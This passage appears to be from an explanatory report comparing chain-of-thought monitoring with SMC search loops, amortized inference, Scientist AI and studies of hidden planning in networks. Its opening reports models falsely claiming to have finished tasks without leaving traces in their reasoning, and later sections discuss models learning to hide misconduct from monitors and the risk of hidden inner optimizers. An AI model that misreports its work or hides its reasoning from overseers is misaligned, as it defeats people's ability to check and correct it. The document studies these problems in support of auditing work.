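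The monitors failed more often when the model didn't need to reason. In some tasks with broken tools, the model only had to claim falsely that it had finished, and some of these lies left no evidence in the chain of thought. The monitors also had trouble detecting when a model had sided with the user in judging a personal dispute. Guan and colleagues call most of the models they tested "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

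These tests used models from 2025. OpenAI concluded at the time, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning hadn't noticeably reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its chains of thought remained legible.

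Davies and Bearman examined what these two companies and Anthropic had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None reported all five indicators the paper recommends, and none published a full set of tests for the three kinds of unfaithful chain. The companies mostly test their own models, with different definitions and settings, so outsiders can't easily check the results or rank the models.

Developers can also make chains less informative by accident. If training penalises signs of misconduct in a chain, the model may learn to leave them out and continue the misconduct. Korbak and colleagues warn that even rewards for good reasoning steps could make chains less faithful, although such rewards might also make models reason more safely.

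### What each method needs

Chains of thought work on a much wider range of tasks than SMC.

| | Chain of thought | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer during the run | None | A potential, and often a twist for partial texts |
| Access to the model | The ability to generate text | Usually the probabilities of its tokens as well |
| Early mistakes | The model may notice one and correct it in a later step | Resampling may drop the text if the scorer detects the mistake |
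| More computation | A longer text, written one token at a time | More particles, which can run in parallel |

Grand and colleagues explain that the need for a scorer has mostly restricted methods like SMC to specific domains. The model must also produce good outputs often enough for a population to contain some. A chain of thought doesn't have SMC's fixed structure, so the model can approach each problem differently. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, a reasoning model can weigh the salary against the move, find that it left out the cost of housing, and start again. An SMC program would need a score for half-written advice, probably from a trained reward model.

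Reasoning models need a scorer during training, for reinforcement learning. Once trained, they can attempt problems that have no scorer, although their training may not have prepared them equally well for all of them. SMC can also do without an external scorer when it is used for power sampling, which favours texts to which the base model already assigns high probability. Power sampling still needs the token probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

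SMC's main practical advantage is that it can compare many texts in parallel. A model can also write out a search in a single chain by trying one option, going back and trying the next, but Grand and colleagues note that the chain's length grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With two options at each of ten steps, a complete search has 1,024 endings. The written search would look much like an SMC record, but a model that has written "the second option is better" can still choose the first, whereas an SMC program has to follow the recorded weights when it resamples.

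### Particles that are chains of thought

The two methods can be combined. In the mathematics experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues, each particle was a worked solution, which is a chain of thought. The log of such a run reliably records which solutions the program copied and their scores, but the text of each solution may still omit or misstate what drove the network's choices.

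Resampling can even make the surviving chains less faithful on average. Suppose a prompt contains a hint, and a process reward model gives low scores to solutions that cite it, because "the professor thinks so" isn't a valid mathematical step. With 100 particles and invented scores, one round of resampling could have this effect:

| Solutions | Number | Score | Expected share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
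| Follow the hint and mention it | 15 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Follow the hint without mentioning it | 45 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Don't use the hint | 40 | 0.8 | 45% |

Resampling reduces the share of hint-following solutions that mention the hint from 25% to about 8%. Training that penalises what a chain contains can have a similar effect, but resampling changes only this run, not the network. If the log includes the dropped texts, an auditor can still find the 15 solutions that mention the hint, but one who reads only the returned solution would probably miss the hint.

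A population of particles also gives an auditor more chains of thought to read. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that this would help the auditor detect some influences on the model's answer, such as a professor's opinion, but would hardly help with others, such as a hint in a data field. Particles that share an opening would also reveal less than the independent samples in that study, because they leave out the same things.

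Grand and colleagues ran SMC and a reasoning model, o1, on the same tasks. They measured whether the texts met the constraints and how coherent they were, but not whether a reader could find out why a text had failed. The monitorability studies tested chains of thought, actions and answers, but no SMC records. Researchers could compare how easy SMC and chain-of-thought reasoning are to inspect by planting the same fault in both systems, such as a misleading hint or a wrong constraint, and measuring how often reviewers find it and how long they take.

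## Compared with search inside the network

A plan can shape a text without appearing in a chain of thought or an SMC record. If a network compares possible continuations in its activations and outputs only one, neither record shows the comparison. The case for an outer loop therefore depends partly on how much networks search internally and whether the loop reduces that search.

### Why training might reward hidden search

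To sample exactly from a target distribution, a model has to weight each next token by Φ*, the average potential of all the completions that could follow. A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, so it can't work through all the completions of a long text. Training it to match the target anyway rewards whatever approximation fits into those layers. The network might memorise which openings tend to lead to completions with high potential. It might also represent a few likely continuations, compare them and favour the tokens that lead to the best one.

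This second method amounts to search inside the network, and it could work better than memorising on unfamiliar problems. An SMC program instead compares continuations in ordinary code. It needs only next-token probabilities from the network, so nobody has to train the network to solve the harder problem.

### Training a network to sample from the target

Amortized inference is the main rival to the outer loop. Developers train a network to produce samples from the target in one pass, and later queries need no search outside the network. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, apply this to text with a missing middle. In one example, X is "The cat was hungry" and Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The network has to write a middle part Z, such as "She ate a mouse", with probability

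p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

The sum is intractable because it runs over every possible text Z between X and Y. If X is a question and Y its answer, Z is a chain of thought that leads from one to the other.

Hu and colleagues fine-tune the language model as a generative flow network (GFlowNet). This reinforcement learning method aims to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the texts with the highest rewards. Here the reward R(Z) is p(XZY), which the original model can calculate. Training compares pairs of texts in which the longer one continues the shorter one:

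penalty = ( log [q(short) / q(long)] − log [R(short) / R(long)] )²

In this formula, q is the probability that the network writes a text and stops there. If the penalty is zero for every pair, q is proportional to R. The training texts can come from any source that can produce every possible text, so the method doesn't need samples from the target.

In a simple test, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had to generate a random whole number between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. After training with PPO, the model wrote valid numbers but still strongly favoured some of them, since every valid number earned the same reward. On a harder task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective from ten labelled examples, GFlowNet training scored 10.9 percentage points higher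 than ordinary fine-tuning.

Amortized inference can't be both exact and fast for every constraint, as Kim and colleagues' puzzle example showed. A program can still correct the network's errors by using the network as a proposal and weighting the texts it generates, because the probability of each text is known. Without that correction, the log contains little beyond the text and its probabilities. In the two-word example, a perfectly trained network would start with B 91% of the time, and the log wouldn't show that A was nine times as likely as B under the original model.

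Amortization can also put something like the loop inside the network. *Position* (2026) discusses networks that learn from many tasks how to use their memory to adapt to new ones. It cites work showing that changes in this memory can implement a Bayes filter, which updates probabilities as new evidence arrives. A particle filter approximates a Bayes filter using particles that a program can log.

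### Scientist AI and hidden agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They suggested a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, to reduce the risk that goals emerge. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train the system to approximate Bayesian probabilities, possibly with GFlowNet objectives.

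In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, an update from July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the safety argument in more detail. They are mainly concerned about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They trace it to imitating human text, which may teach a model human drives, and to training that rewards outputs for their effects on people. Their Predictor would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would separate facts from claims, so "the drug works" in a press release would become "the company said that the drug works".

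The Predictor could answer a question directly or with the help of an Explainer, a trained network that proposes relevant statements, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor would estimate how likely each statement is to be true, and the program would average over the statements to get an answer. The Explainer therefore does amortized inference, but its proposals are sentences a person can read. Any agency the system needs would go into ordinary code around the network, where auditors could check it. In an SMC program, the potential likewise defines what the program selects for.

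Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the Predictor would be free of internal search. They argue that training gives it no reason to search for ways to influence the world, because the consequences of its answers never affect its training. Their main theorem limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward harm. The strength of the bound depends on both arguments, and it doesn't cover harm from ordinary mistakes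 or deliberate misuse.

An inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal, could still arise. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous one would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to distort many safety-related predictions in a consistent way. They acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into statements. Hidden search and hidden goals are separate problems, since a network can compare possible futures to predict them without favouring any.

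The 2025 plan also used Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that such a guardrail couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It also suggests there may be no reason to use the untrusted system if the two are equally capable. Hand-written potentials have a similar weakness, because a check simple enough to read may miss what a more capable model can do.

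### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers some of the clearest evidence of internal look-ahead. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, in which ordinary code tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the tree search and studied the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each had one best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves.

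The researchers made a small change to each position, ran the network on both versions, and then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original run. If the preferred move became much less likely, that square had held important information. In layer 10, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not directly involved in the change or in the first or third move, replacing the activations of the most important one would, on average, reduce it only to about 37%.

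The information also moved from later moves to earlier ones. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often linked the third move's square to the first's. Setting this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values, substantially lowered the odds the network gave the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe, a small model trained to read the activations, identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

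Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they showed that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found signs that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that the network ultimately gets wrong, and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead when it chooses a move.

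### Plans that improve with extra computation

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found more complete evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game, and updates its memory three times before each move.

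Probes on this memory could predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, from both ends. A route sometimes changed when the initial route was blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

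To test whether these plans caused the moves, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's memory to favour the long one. With alterations to the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random alterations. When the player had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The plans also improved when the researchers made the player wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The network was reasoning in its hidden state, without writing anything down. An ordinary transformer can't repeat its layers like this between tokens, but a language model that fed its activations back through the network could, and its chain of thought wouldn't show the extra updates.

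A programmer could log the Sokoban network's entire memory, 2,048 numbers in each of three layers, but nobody could read a plan from that log without the probes.

### Rhymes planned before the line begins

Language models can also plan, at least when they write rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how Lindsey and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activation patterns for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", appeared at the end of a couplet's first line, six tokens before the model predicted "rabbit". The same test on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, found no sign of planning. Gemma seemed to choose its rhyme late, from the sounds and themes of nearby words.

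*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning strictly. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and influence the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a" before it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

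Two other studies also find more planning in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line. Probes at the line break were more accurate than probes at the first token of the new line, by 0.11 for Gemma-3 1B and 0.38 for Gemma-3 27B. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more in models trained to follow instructions.

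### Reading plans from activations

A technique from 2026, the Jacobian lens, makes some of these plans readable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect what the model writes later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix that turns the layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring tokens are those the activations tend to make the model write at some point, though it may never write them in the current text.

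Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The replacement changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

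The lens can also reveal reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, and the lens showed "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

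Of the four tests for a record, the lens does best on readability and causation. It also allows some prediction, though less exactly than the weights in an SMC record do. It does worst on completeness, because the patterns it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

Some computation doesn't depend on these patterns. When the model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named a French author instead of a Spanish one but still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more complex abilities. The lens may therefore capture much of the deliberate reasoning that matters to an auditor but miss routine processing.

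### Plans that all particles share

An SMC program leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so it can't remove planning that the model has already learned. Next-token training can reward such planning, because a model that computes that "accountant" is likely to come up can better predict the "an" before it. Keeping the search outside the network avoids training the network for a harder task, but doesn't simplify the computation it already does.

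Some plans also arise before the particles differ. Suppose ten particles complete the couplet about the soldier, and a potential requires the last word to be "light". All the particles start with the same first line, so the base model's activations at the line break are identical. If the plan in those activations makes 95% of second lines end in "fight" and 5% in "light", all ten particles fail in about 60% of runs. In those runs, the record would show ten rejected lines but not the plan behind them.

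A single Jacobian lens reading at the line break could reveal this plan for all ten particles, and further readings could show where their plans diverge. Adding these readings to an SMC record would require access to the model's activations as well as its token probabilities.

### Search inside the twist

A learned twist can bring back the search that the outer loop was meant to replace, this time inside the twist network. The optimal twist is Φ*, so training rewards the network for predicting how texts will end. On problems like Kim and colleagues' puzzles, that training could reward the same internal search as training a network to sample from the target directly.

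Leela gives some reason to expect that a twist could depend on look-ahead inside its network. Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from the current position, much as a twist estimates the prospects of a partial text. The same transformer produces both the moves and the estimates, so it is plausible that the estimates depend on look-ahead too. This is untested, because Jenner and colleagues measured only the effect of look-ahead on the moves.

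A better twist also reduces the work the loop has to do. In some of Puri and colleagues' mathematics experiments, much of the computation that predicted which solutions would succeed took place inside a reward model several times larger than the model that wrote them.

SMC still has an advantage over a network trained to sample directly, because its record contains the twist's values, which an auditor can check against the finished texts.

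### Training the loop's results into the weights

Kim, Nam and Lee used self-distillation to help with rare constraints. They fine-tuned the base model on texts from its own SMC runs and continued to run SMC afterwards. A developer who wanted faster output could instead use the fine-tuned model alone, but would then have no particles or record of them.

Leela's network was trained this way, on games in which an earlier version used tree search, so the results of an outer loop shaped its weights. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside the network, but only after detailed work on its activations. They had no comparison network trained without search data, so they can't show that this data caused the look-ahead, and the Sokoban network learned to plan without such data.

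### What it costs to keep the search visible

Developers can keep more of the search in readable text and code, but each way of doing so has a cost.

| Design | What it keeps visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written potentials only | The rule behind each score | It works only for requirements that a programmer can express in code |
| Twist estimated from written completions | The possible endings behind each estimate | The base model has to write many extra completions at every step |
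| Learned twist used only for resampling | Rejected openings and their scores | It can need far more particles |
| No training on SMC output | The selection among particles for each new query | Every query needs a full SMC run |
| Small base model | Probably more of the planning, because less of it happens inside the model | The model knows less and writes worse |

Hand-written potentials are the most reliable of these when they cover most of what the user wants. In Loula and colleagues' tests on molecules, a small model with SMC beat a larger one that had only a mask. On database queries, where the check covered less of the task, the small model with SMC did worse than the larger one unaided. Grand and colleagues' small model met formal constraints well but wrote less coherent sentences than GPT-4o.

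Using a small model also doesn't rule out hidden planning, given the results of *What's the plan?*. The studies of rhymes and short phrases don't show how much a small model plans when it writes code or solves math problems. They also don't test whether placing a model inside an SMC loop changes how much it plans.

Grand and colleagues partly avoid the loss of capability by dividing the work between a large planner and a small follower. The planner may search internally while deciding how to write the program, but it produces a short piece of code that a person can check before running it. The follower still limits the quality of the text.
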